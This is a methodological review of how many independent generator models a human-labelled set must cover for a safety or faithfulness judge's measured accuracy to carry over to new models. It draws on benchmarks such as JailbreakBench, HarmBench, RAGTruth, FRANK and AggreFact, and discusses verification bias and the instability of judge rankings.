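# How many independent systems a safety benchmark must sample to generalize to new models

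## What does a safety benchmark sample, and to what should it generalize?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce text that their developers want to prevent, such as instructions for a crime or a summary that contradicts its source. Safety benchmarks measure how often this happens. Researchers give each model a fixed list of prompts and count the bad answers. There are too many answers for people to read, so a second program, called a judge, usually does the counting. The judge may be another language model with written instructions, a classifier trained for the purpose, or a simpler metric that compares texts.

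Judges make mistakes, so researchers have to test them too. In this test, called meta-evaluation, people label a set of model outputs and researchers compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. The labelled outputs often come from only a few models, but the judge then scores many others, including some built after the labelling. The question is how many models the labelled set needs, and how unrelated they must be, before a good result for the judge holds for a model outside the set.

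### From prompt to label

Each item in a labelled set begins with a prompt given to a system, which is a model together with settings such as its standing instructions and the amount of randomness in its word choice. The judge reads the system's output, usually next to the prompt, and gives a verdict. A person reads the same text and gives a label. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts this in symbols. A system L turns a prompt P into a response R, the judge J returns 1 or 0 for that response, and an ideal criterion s returns the answer that an expert applying the policy correctly would give. Researchers want to know s but observe J, and the human labels are their best approximation to s.

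A harm label depends on how the benchmark defines harm, so a judge's accuracy is always accuracy under one such definition. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tests jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In one item, the goal is a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details, and the model responds with such an email, including a subject line that urges the reader to update an account. The benchmark's judging instructions count a response as unsafe only if it contains harmful content that answers the request in specific detail, so a reply that opens with "Sure" but delivers nothing harmful counts as safe. *HarmBench* (2024), another jailbreak benchmark, also counts clear attempts as harmful, so a script for secretly recording keystrokes counts even if its code has errors.

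A faithfulness label records whether the source supports a summary. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the agency rejected the vaccine is unfaithful, even if it is fluent. Much of the best evidence about judges concerns summarization, translation and question answering. Results from those fields are a reason to suspect the same of harm judges, but they don't establish it.

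### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can miss a harmful output or flag an acceptable one, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between these errors. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) compares two judges on the same 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of which violate a safety policy.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Acceptable outputs passed | 784 of 917 | 848 of 917 |
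| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Youden's J (unrelated to judge J above) is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge no better than chance scores 0. Judge B has higher plain accuracy because acceptable outputs make up 91.7% of the set and it passes more of them. A program that flagged nothing would be 91.7% accurate, more than either judge, but its J would be 0.

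Collot and colleagues prefer J for a reason that has to do with what judges are for. If a share x of a model's outputs is truly harmful, the judge on average flags a share

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

If two models' true shares differ by Δx and a judge has the same error rates on both, their flagged shares differ by J × Δx. A true gap of ten percentage points becomes about six points under judge A and about five under judge B. Selecting the judge with the highest balanced accuracy from a group of three picked the one that best ranked five models in 75% of 100,000 simulated contests, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. However, each simulated judge had the same error rates on all five models. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a judge that treats some models' outputs differently from others' may distort estimates of harm, whichever metric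 was used to select it.

### Choosing a judge and certifying one

Researchers use labelled sets for two purposes, which have different requirements. One is to choose among judges. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 labelled items, 200 from jailbreak attacks and 100 harmless ones. Agreement with the majority of three human experts ranged from 56.0% for a rule that matches fixed phrases to 90.7% for Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt. GPT-4 came second with 90.3%, a difference of one output in 300, and Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B mainly because anyone can download it and repeat the test. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) similarly compares seven safety classifiers on Chinese questions and answers.

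The other job is to certify one judge, which then scores models on its own. *HarmBench* trained a classifier, checked it on hand-labelled outputs and then evaluated 33 models. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, compares three judges with human ratings of outputs from three models. The correlations are 0.949 or higher, and from these three models the paper draws the general conclusion that any single judge reliably approximates human judgment.

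Choosing among judges requires only their ranking to carry over to new models, while certifying a judge requires its accuracy to carry over too. If every judge loses ten points of accuracy on a new model, the choice is still right but the certificate is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled calibration set and use them to remove the resulting bias from its scores. Correcting a new model's score this way is more demanding than certification, because both rates have to hold for that model.

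In practice, one set often serves both purposes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B and then used it to score attacks on four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of the 200 attack items in the labelled set came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

### Many outputs, few systems

A labelled set samples prompts, outputs and systems, and it can include many of one but few of another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compares judges on 2,000 responses, which two researchers labelled by hand without knowing which model or attack had produced each one. The responses answered only 50 harmful requests and came from four models: Vicuna-13B, Gemma-7B and two closely related sizes of Llama 2. Systems can also be unevenly represented. Of the 200 attack items in *JailbreakBench*, 160 came from Vicuna, 20 from Llama 2 and ten each from Mistral and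 Llama 3.

The number of systems matters because a judge's mistakes are probably not random across outputs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 100 outputs from the *JailbreakBench* set, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. A human annotator who saw only the rewritten versions gave almost exactly the original labels. When the outputs were rewritten as stories, the *HarmBench* judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer than before but wrongly flagged more acceptable outputs. The samples are small (the *HarmBench* judge's 24-point increase is 12 outputs out of 50), and the rewriting was artificial. But models do differ in how they write, and a judge that misjudges outputs because of one model's style will do so repeatedly on that model's outputs.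 Five hundred labels from one system then measure the same weakness very precisely but provide little information about the next system.

Suppose a labelled set contains 2,000 outputs, 500 from each of four systems, so the number of systems is K = 4 and the number of labelled outputs per system is n = 500. A judge whose accuracy averages 85% over the four systems might be right 85% of the time on each, or it might score 95%, 90%, 80% and 75%. The between-system variance, τ², measures how much the judge's true accuracy differs from one system to another. It is zero in the first case and large in the second. Sensitivity is harder to estimate than accuracy because it uses only the harmful outputs. If one output in ten is harmful, the set includes 200 harmful outputs, and the judge's sensitivity on each system is estimated from about 50.

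### Three things the 85% could mean

Read narrowly, the figure describes the four labelled systems. The researcher must still assume that the labelled prompts and outputs fairly represent what those systems receive and produce in use, and that the settings don't change. These are substantial assumptions, since jailbreak prompts are hardly typical traffic. But more labels from the same four systems make the estimate more precise, and 2,000 is plenty for many purposes.

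A researcher can also read the 85% more broadly, as a forecast for other systems of the same kind, such as other small open chat models of the same generation. The four systems are then themselves a sample, and the researcher has to assume that they are exchangeable with the new one, meaning that the new system can count as one more draw from the population that supplied the first four. The researcher also has to define that population. Researchers don't choose models at random, and their choices depend a good deal on convenience. For their summarization dataset, for example, Pagnoni and colleagues collected model outputs that were already public, and they used different models for their two collections of news articles because those were the ones available.

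Even under exchangeability, an average over systems differs from a forecast for one. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, checks two judges against human labels on outputs from five models. Its GPT-based judge agreed with the human labels especially poorly on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, so the five-model average overstates its agreement on those two. A user with one new model needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the judge's accuracy on that model, because an interval for the average will usually be too narrow.

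Statisticians have long separated these two readings. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, does so for benchmark questions. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. The same reasoning applies to systems as to questions.

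Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how much a reported number can depend on whether the models used stand for any capable model or are the only models of interest. In that tutorial, three language models rate texts by learners of English, and the scores are simulated. The generalizability coefficient, roughly the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between the texts, is 0.93 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, on the same data. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about those three models, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making. The models there are raters rather than writers, but a labelled set from four generators presents the same choice.

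In the most ambitious reading, the 85% applies to the next frontier model, the most capable system of its day. The researcher must then assume everything above and also that the population does not change, meaning that whatever is new about the model does not affect the judge. Four systems from last year cannot show this, even if they represent last year's systems well.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (November 2026) includes a rare direct check of a judge's labels on both older and newer models. The study examines code that language models write to predict risks such as harm to a child. One label records whether a model's explanation accurately describes its code, which is closer to faithfulness than to harm, though no summary is involved. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with one of the researchers on 86 of 90 child-welfare responses from older Claude models, with a kappa (agreement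 corrected for chance) of 0.84. The team then repeated the check on five newer frontier models.

On the main sample of 105 responses, raw agreement was higher than before, at 102 of 105. But the judge had rated every explanation accurate, and the three disagreements were the three inaccurate ones. Its sensitivity to inaccurate explanations was therefore 0, with a specificity of 1 and a J of 0. On a different label, whether the code estimated the right quantity, the same judge agreed with the researcher in 104 of 105 cases, with a kappa of 0.95, so some of its skill clearly did carry over. Three cases also don't prove that the judge could no longer detect inaccuracies. It caught some in a separate sample of 45 responses that the team had picked for difficulty, and a judge that catches half of all inaccuracies will miss all three one time in eight.

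## How many systems lie behind the labels in existing benchmarks?

The number of models on a safety benchmark's leaderboard is easy to find, but the number behind its judge's human labels often isn't.

### Leaderboards without new labels

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) ranks 56 models by how often they comply with 440 requests that they should refuse. The researchers trained a version of Mistral-7B to score the answers. The evidence for its accuracy comes from a separate set of 7,040 answers, which six of the researchers labelled by hand. The leaderboard can't be used to check the judge, because its scores come with no human labels. Only the systems that wrote the 7,040 labelled answers therefore count towards K in a test of the judge, and the paper describes them only as "different LLMs".

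The researchers used 2,640 of the labels to train judges and the other 4,400 to test them. Training raised the Mistral judge's kappa from 0.54 to 0.81. However, both parts contain answers to the same 440 requests. Half of the answers respond to altered versions of the requests, such as translations or slang, and the paper calls these out-of-distribution. Altering the requests doesn't necessarily change which systems answer them, and the paper doesn't state whether any system appears only in the test part.

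*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, grades systems on 12,000 confidential prompts. Its judge combines several language models. MLCommons trained some of them on answers from "several AI systems", each labelled by three people, and used "a small number of human ratings" to assess and improve the judge. It keeps the exact models and the training data secret so that a developer can't copy the judge, filter a system's outputs with it and get a perfect grade. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from finding out whether a newly graded system resembles the ones on which people checked the judge. That matters because, according to the paper, judge error is the largest source of uncertainty in the grades.

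### Ten labelled sets

The table below counts the systems whose outputs people labeled and leaves out any leaderboard built on those labels. For harm, it includes *HarmBench*, the two sets above and four more. *BeaverTails* (2023) contains answers to provocative questions, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) contains answers that people rated by their usefulness to an attacker. *WildGuard* (2024) includes a test set for moderation tools, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has labels for much newer models.

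The table's faithfulness entries start with the FRANK summaries of Pagnoni and colleagues. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark unsupported passages in texts that models wrote from supplied documents or data (retrieval-augmented generation). In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) added human labels to summaries by ten of the models on an existing leaderboard.

A model fine-tuned from another belongs to the same family as that model. The last column is "yes" if the paper's sampling or results show that the researchers knew which model wrote each output.

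| Labelled set | Human-labelled outputs | Generators (families) | Newest generator | Labels per generator | Generator known for each output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | | | | | |
| *BeaverTails*, 30k version | 30,207 | 1 (1) | Alpaca-7B, 2023 | 30,207 | Yes |
| *HarmBench*, classifier validation | 600 | Up to 33 (about 8) | Several from late 2023 | Not stated | Not stated |
| *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* | 1,361 | 4 (3) | Dolphin (Mixtral), 2023 | Uneven | Yes |
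| *WildGuard*, test set | 1,725 | 8 (5) | Dolphin (Llama 3 8B), 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |
| *SORRY-Bench* | 7,040 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *AILuminate* | "A small number" | "Several" in training data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 | 2 (2) for 400 of the labels | Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 400 across the two | Yes, for those 400 |
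| **Faithfulness** | | | | | |
| Pagnoni and colleagues, FRANK | 2,250 | 9 (8 designs) | BART, 2019 | 250 | Yes |
| Niu and colleagues, RAGTruth | 17,790 | 6 (3) | Mistral-7B-Instruct, 2023 | 2,965 | Yes |
| Bao and colleagues, FaithBench | 660 | 10 (8) | Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 66 | Yes |

Small samples of systems are common. None of these sets can be shown to test a judge on more than ten generators. *HarmBench* might, because its 600 completions came from a pool of 33 models, but an even split would have left only about 18 completions per model. The 2026 sets described in the previous section are no broader, with five models in *MultiBreak* and three in *UniSAFE*. The table can't show how much this matters, because a judge tested only on Alpaca-7B may be just as accurate on every other model. These are also well-known sets, not a random sample of all benchmarks.

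The three faithfulness sets are better documented than the harm sets. Each has an equal number of labels per generator, while most of the harm sets don't include these counts. Without a record of which model wrote each output, nobody can calculate a judge's accuracy separately for each system, even if the benchmark sampled many systems.

Merging existing datasets, as *MiniCheck* (2024) does to build the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, is an easy way to add systems, but only if the datasets used different generators. Researchers often pick the same ones. Llama 2 models, for instance, generated outputs for *HarmBench*, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and RAGTruth.

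### Equal numbers of outputs, unequal numbers of errors

Even a dataset with the same number of outputs from each system can test a judge's sensitivity mainly on some systems and its specificity mainly on others. RAGTruth contains 2,965 responses from each of its six models, but the models made unsupported statements at very different rates. The counts below follow from the totals Niu and colleagues report for each model.

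| Generators | Unfaithful responses | Faithful responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 807 (11%) | 5,123 (51%) |
| Three Llama 2 models | 4,904 (64%) | 3,991 (39%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1,953 (25%) | 1,012 (10%) |
| Total | 7,664 | 10,126 |

A judge's overall sensitivity on this set depends mostly on how well it detects errors by Llama 2 and Mistral, whereas half of its specificity comes from the GPT models. A judge could therefore raise its score by recognizing which model wrote a response. A program that flagged every Llama and Mistral response and passed every GPT response, without reading the sources, would have a sensitivity of 0.89, a specificity of 0.51 and a Youden's J of 0.40 overall, but a J of 0 on each model taken separately.

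Better models make fewer errors, which leaves fewer to test a judge on. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, only 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers were unfaithful. FRANK has the opposite problem with one of its older systems, the pointer-generator network, which wrote 250 of the labelled one-sentence summaries. More than 96% of them contained factual errors, so a judge's specificity on that system is estimated from fewer than ten error-free summaries.

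Researchers who study harmful responses face this shortage too, and some respond by choosing systems that misbehave more. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* began with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but few of its jailbreaks worked on them, so it added Dolphin, a version of Mixtral trained to remove its safety training. Labelling stopped when the $2,500 budget ran out, after annotators had covered 17 kinds of jailbreak for GPT-3.5 and Dolphin, nine for Llama 2 and four for GPT-4. *WildGuard* also used Dolphin models for three of its eight generators, and it instructed the generators to comply with some requests and refuse others. These choices supply enough harmful examples to estimate sensitivity, but many of the examples come from systems that differ from the well-defended ones whose rare failures a safety benchmark most needs to catch.

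### New judges on old outputs

Human labels are expensive, so researchers reuse them for years. *CORTEX* (2026) uses RAGTruth to test a method for detecting unsupported words, and describes the dataset as the only public one of its kind with sufficiently detailed human labels. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The responses in RAGTruth come from 2023 models, so both papers test their methods on mistakes those models made.

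*ReDeEP* (2024) added responses from Llama 3 8B, labeled by three hired annotators, and *LUMINA* (2025) used a test set extended with that model. This brings the number of generators from six to seven, though three of the first six were also from the Llama family.

Safety judges are in a similar position. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Most of its analyses used two new sets of user requests. The third set was a sample of 1,000 requests and model responses from *SORRY-Bench*.

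Reusing a benchmark lets researchers compare judges from different years directly on identical outputs. But ten papers that test judges on RAGTruth provide evidence about the same six or seven systems. Agreement among the papers may reflect what those systems have in common.

### When a judge helps to choose its own test

Researchers often use a judge's verdicts to decide which outputs people will label, so the number of systems is only part of the problem. Most outputs of a well-defended model are harmless, and a random sample would waste much of the annotators' time. *HarmBench* built its validation set from completions that its own classifier had marked positive and others it had marked negative. *AI Security Leaderboard* balances its 400 labels from Grok and Gemini between attempts that its automatic judge counted as jailbreaks and those it didn't.

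Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. If doctors give the definitive examination mainly to patients who test positive, they will miss many of the people the test wrongly cleared, and the test will look more sensitive than it is. The invented counts below show the same effect for a judge that has scored 10,000 outputs, 900 of them harmful. Each column shows what researchers would find if they labelled a different part of those outputs.

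| | All 10,000 outputs | 300 flagged and 300 passed | Only flagged outputs | Only disagreements with a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 600 | 180 | 600 | 150 |
| Harmful, passed | 300 | 10 | 0 | 150 |
| Acceptable, flagged | 400 | 120 | 400 | 250 |
| Acceptable, passed | 8,700 | 290 | 0 | 250 |
| Sensitivity | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
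| Youden's J | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The judge is the same in every column, but its measured sensitivity rises from 0.67 to 0.95 in the balanced sample. This happens because researchers label three in ten of the outputs it flagged but only one in 30 of the 9,000 it passed, which include all the harmful outputs it missed. The uneven labeling also lowers specificity and reduces plain accuracy from 93% to 78%, so the bias can make the judge look worse as well as better. If researchers label only flagged outputs, they can't observe any misses.

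None of this depends on K, so the columns would look the same whether the 10,000 outputs came from two systems or 50. Selection can also create apparent differences between systems. Suppose the judge had the same error rates on another system, half of whose outputs were harmful. A balanced sample from that system would put the judge's sensitivity at about 0.78 instead of 0.95. A researcher who took these figures at face value would wrongly conclude that the judge's accuracy differed between the two systems.

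Selecting outputs by one judge's verdicts also biases comparisons between judges. The distortion in the balanced column affects the judge whose verdicts determined the sample, while a second judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would, on average, keep its true sensitivity and specificity on the same 600 outputs. In *HarmBench*, the classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, more often than the other classifiers tested. The classifier that picked the completions was presumably an early version, since the team developed the final one afterwards. But the team also tuned the prompts that guided the final version's training for accuracy on these same completions, which is a separate reason to expect lower agreement on new ones.

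Researchers can undo the effect of balanced sampling if they know how many outputs the judge flagged and passed in the whole collection. In the example, each labelled output that the judge passed represents 30 outputs, so the ten misses represent 300 and the estimated sensitivity returns to 0.67. The correction is unbiased but imprecise. The estimate would be 0.74 if the sample contained seven misses and 0.61 if it contained 13. To correct the figures for each system, researchers also need that system's counts.

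The same reasoning applies to *AI Security Leaderboard*, whose automatic judge missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks among 600 labelled attempts. If the judge counted far fewer than half of all Grok and Gemini attempts as successful, the balanced sample understates its miss rate on those two models.

### Keeping only the disputed cases

To choose their summaries, Bao and colleagues instead ran five automatic detectors on the output of ten models, the broadest documented mix of generators in the audit. They kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, reasoning that obvious errors need no human attention. After they removed unsuitable passages, 66 remained.

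All twelve detectors they then tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this poor performance follows from the selection rule. When two judges give opposite verdicts on an output, exactly one is right, so their accuracies on a set of such outputs must add up to 100%. Two equally good judges, each with a J of 0.62 on the full collection, therefore both have a J of 0 on their disagreements, as the last column of the table above shows.

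The summaries do seem hard in their own right, since three detectors from *MiniCheck* that played no part in the selection still scored only 51% to 55%. But in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), judges with a different prompting method scored 60.8% to 84.0% on FaithBench. GPT-4o scored 79.5%, up from 56.3% in the original test. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors may not hold for ordinary summaries. FaithBench is therefore useful for finding where judges fail, but it can't provide the error rates needed to correct a model's score.

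A benchmark's labels can depend on the model that judged the outputs as well as the models that wrote them. HalluRAG, a question-answering set that *LUMINA* uses, contains answers from two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o labelled the answers and a person then verified the labels, so a test of GPT-4o on this set would partly compare the model with its own labels.

A milder version occurs when researchers recheck only the labels that a judge disputes. For the *WildGuard* test set, three annotators labelled each item, and the researchers then inspected the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with them. *AI Security Leaderboard* used a second round of labelling for every disagreement between the automatic judge and the first human label, and kept it blind so that annotators wouldn't simply defer to the judge. Such rechecks can correct labels that wrongly count against the judge, but they miss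 any mistake the judge shares with the first annotators, which still counts as a success for the judge. On the *WildGuard* set, GPT-4 had the highest F1 score for recognizing harmful responses (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct), but it led the runner-up by only 77.3 to 76.8, a gap that a few corrected labels could account for.

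## Does the ranking of judges change with the systems they are tested on?

A researcher choosing among judges needs only their ranking to stay the same on new systems. The most detailed test of this comes from research on news summarization.

### Old and new summarizers in AggreFact

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* that metrics for factual errors had improved mainly at catching errors that current summarizers no longer made. They merged nine human-labelled datasets, including FRANK, into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the model that produced them. The old group covers 14 models from before the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group has five early Transformer models, such as GPT-2. The newest group has BART, T5 and PEGASUS, which developers first trained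 on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned to summarize.

The team tested nine metrics. QAFactEval generates questions about the summary, answers them from the article and compares the answers. SummaC-Conv and the simpler SummaC-ZS use a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and apply it to each pair of summary and article sentences. Four metrics are prompts that ask ChatGPT for a verdict or a score. To turn scores into verdicts, the researchers used separate validation summaries to choose a cut-off for each metric on each dataset and age group.

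AggreFact has two parts because its articles come from two news collections. The table gives each metric's balanced accuracy on the CNN/DM part (articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*), with ranks in brackets.

| Metric | Old systems (2,166 summaries) | Early Transformers (375) | Newest systems (559) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 (1) | 69.1 (3) | 61.6 (5) |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 (2) | 69.8 (2) | 70.3 (1) |
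| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 (3) | 76.5 (1) | 63.3 (4) |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 (4) | 64.5 (6) | 66.2 (2) |
| ChatGPT, one to five stars | 71.2 (5) | 65.8 (5) | 55.8 (7) |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 71.0 (6) | 63.6 (8) | 48.0 (9) |
| DAE | 69.7 (7) | 67.9 (4) | 59.4 (6) |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 66.7 (8) | 60.4 (9) | 49.7 (8) |
| QuestEval | 65.2 (9) | 64.3 (7) | 63.7 (3) |

QAFactEval drops from first place on the old systems to fifth on the newest. QuestEval rises from last to third, mostly because its accuracy hardly changes while the average over all nine metrics falls from 72.6 to 59.8. Thirteen of the 36 pairs of metrics switch order between the old systems and the newest.

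A researcher who ignored the age groups would have seen little of this, because old systems wrote 70% of the test summaries. When each group is weighted by its size, the pooled ranking orders only three pairs of metrics differently from the old systems' ranking, but ten pairs differently from the newest systems' ranking. SummaC-Conv narrowly leads the pooled ranking, with 76.2 to QAFactEval's 75.6, and is also the best metric for the newest systems. A researcher who chose QAFactEval instead would have done much worse on those systems.

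### Does the result survive a closer look?

The other part of AggreFact uses XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and shows no such general decline. Eight metrics have scores for all three age groups there, and six of them did better on the newest systems than on the old ones. QAFactEval rose from 60.5 to 65.9. Among these eight, SummaC-Conv ranked first on both the old and the newest systems. ChatGPT's star ratings ranked first on the middle group but sixth on the old one. DAE, which is not one of the eight, had the highest score on the newest systems, 73.1, but its developers had trained it on labels for the older summaries, so Tang and colleagues left it out of the comparison there.

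The choice of cut-off can also change the ranking. When the researchers allowed each metric only one cut-off for all the newest CNN/DM summaries, QuestEval came first with 70.2 and QAFactEval second with 67.8, while SummaC-Conv fell from first to fifth with 61.0. A single cut-off is closer to normal use, since a researcher with a new model usually has no labels for tuning a new cut-off. The margins of error are three to four points, so QuestEval's lead over QAFactEval could easily be due to chance. On the XSum part, by contrast, all nine metrics kept the same order under both rules.

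SummaC-Conv's lead in the table also depends on a single dataset. On the newest systems, it scored 82.7 on SummEval but only 60.1 on FRANK and 64.9 on CLIFF. Without SummEval, which contributes 200 of the 559 summaries, DAE would lead with 67.4 and SummaC-Conv would be third with 63.4. Another 34 summaries come from the Polytope dataset, where every metric's score is a multiple of 1/34. Evidently all 34 have the same label, so those scores reflect only one kind of error. QAFactEval scored 32.4 on them and would rank fourth instead of fifth without them.

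QAFactEval's decline is better supported than SummaC-Conv's rise because the decline also appears within single datasets, where the annotators and their instructions stayed the same. On FRANK's CNN/DM summaries, QAFactEval scored 77.3 on old systems, 64.6 on the early Transformer and 54.7 on the newest system. It ranked first on the old systems but fell behind DAE, QuestEval and both SummaC metrics on the newest one. On SummEval it fell from first to third. DAE took first place on FRANK and SummaC-Conv took it on SummEval, so these results don't settle which metric to use instead. The newest system in these FRANK summaries is a single model, BART, so QAFactEval's drop there could reflect something peculiar to BART.

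### One very bad system

AggreFact compares metrics summary by summary. Researchers who want a judge for a leaderboard often instead average its scores for each system and check how well these averages correlate with average human scores. Each system then supplies only one data point, however many of its outputs people labelled, and one unusual system can determine which judge looks best.

The invented scores below show how. Four of the systems are similar in quality and the fifth is much worse.

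| | Human score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 70 | 52 | 50 |
| System 2 | 71 | 50 | 52 |
| System 3 | 72 | 50 | 54 |
| System 4 | 73 | 52 | 56 |
| System 5 | 40 | 30 | 51 |
| Correlation, all five | | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Correlation, first four | | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Judge A's scores correlate almost perfectly with the human scores, although they are uninformative apart from a very low score for the worst system, while judge B puts the four good systems in the right order but has a mediocre correlation. The reason is that Pearson's r, the usual correlation coefficient, multiplies each system's distance from the average human score by its distance from the judge's average score and adds up the products. For judge A, the worst system, system 5, is so far from both averages that it contributes 80% of the total.

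*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found this effect in an annual machine translation competition. The paper measured how far each system's human score was from the median, divided that by a typical distance from the median, and treated the system as an outlier if the result was above 2.5. (System 5 above would get about 21.) Two of the 22 English–German systems were outliers. The correlation between the metric YiSi-2 and human scores was 0.92 with those two systems included and −0.01 without them.

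Removing the outliers lowered the scores of better metrics less. On the same 22 systems, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while the neural metric ESIM fell from 0.99 to 0.93. For Kazakh–English, removing two of the 11 systems reversed the order of two metrics. With all 11 systems, chrF, which compares sequences of letters, scored 0.98 and BLEU 0.95. Without those two, chrF scored 0.77 and BLEU 0.91.

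An outlier can also make a useful metric look bad. For Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues removed one system. But giving a terrible system a good score is a failing, as with judge B, and leaving out the outlier would hide it. They therefore caution against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from low correlations among a few good systems. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 over the top four. With only 10 to 15 systems for most language pairs, they could not tell whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve.

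A similar problem affects judges of chatbots' general quality. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) studied eight popular automatic evaluators, most of which use a language model to compare a system's answers with those of a reference model. It measured each evaluator's agreement with people using Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it reverses. One version of AlpacaEval had the highest τ, 0.869, meaning it ordered about 93% of pairs as people did. Among pairs that it scored less than two points apart, about the size of improvement that papers typically report, its τ was 0.196, meaning it ordered roughly 60% as people did.

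The order of the evaluators changed too. AlpacaEval and MixEval-Hard were the top two over all systems, but they came fifth and sixth among the seven evaluators with enough close pairs. Part of this decline comes from the method, because Xu and colleagues defined closeness by each evaluator's own scores. They therefore tested each evaluator on the pairs its scores separated least, rather than on a common set. The human ranking is also least certain for models of similar quality. Still, developers use these evaluators to choose between similar models, and a high correlation over very different models is poor evidence for that use.

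### Safety judges, one generator at a time

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on harm judges. It mainly studied whether safety classifiers' stated confidence matched their accuracy, but it also reports their F1 scores on *HarmBench* outputs separately for each of the ten models that wrote them. The table shows the scores of five classifiers on four of those models.

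| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | OpenChat | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* classifier (Mistral) | 80.0 | 92.3 | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 | 74.2 | 76.6 | 92.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 31.2 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 89.3 |

The top of the ranking is quite stable. One of the two *HarmBench* classifiers came first or tied for first on nine of the ten generators, and on the tenth, Starling, Llama-Guard3 led by only 0.3 points. But *HarmBench* tuned its classifiers on outputs like these, so they might not lead elsewhere.

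The order of the other judges varies much more. Among six of them, Llama-Guard2 ranked first on four generators, including Llama 2, and Llama-Guard3 ranked first on another four. Aegis-Guard-Defensive ranked first on OpenChat and MD-Judge on Zephyr. A researcher who tested these six judges only on Llama 2 would have chosen Llama-Guard2, which ranked fifth on Zephyr.

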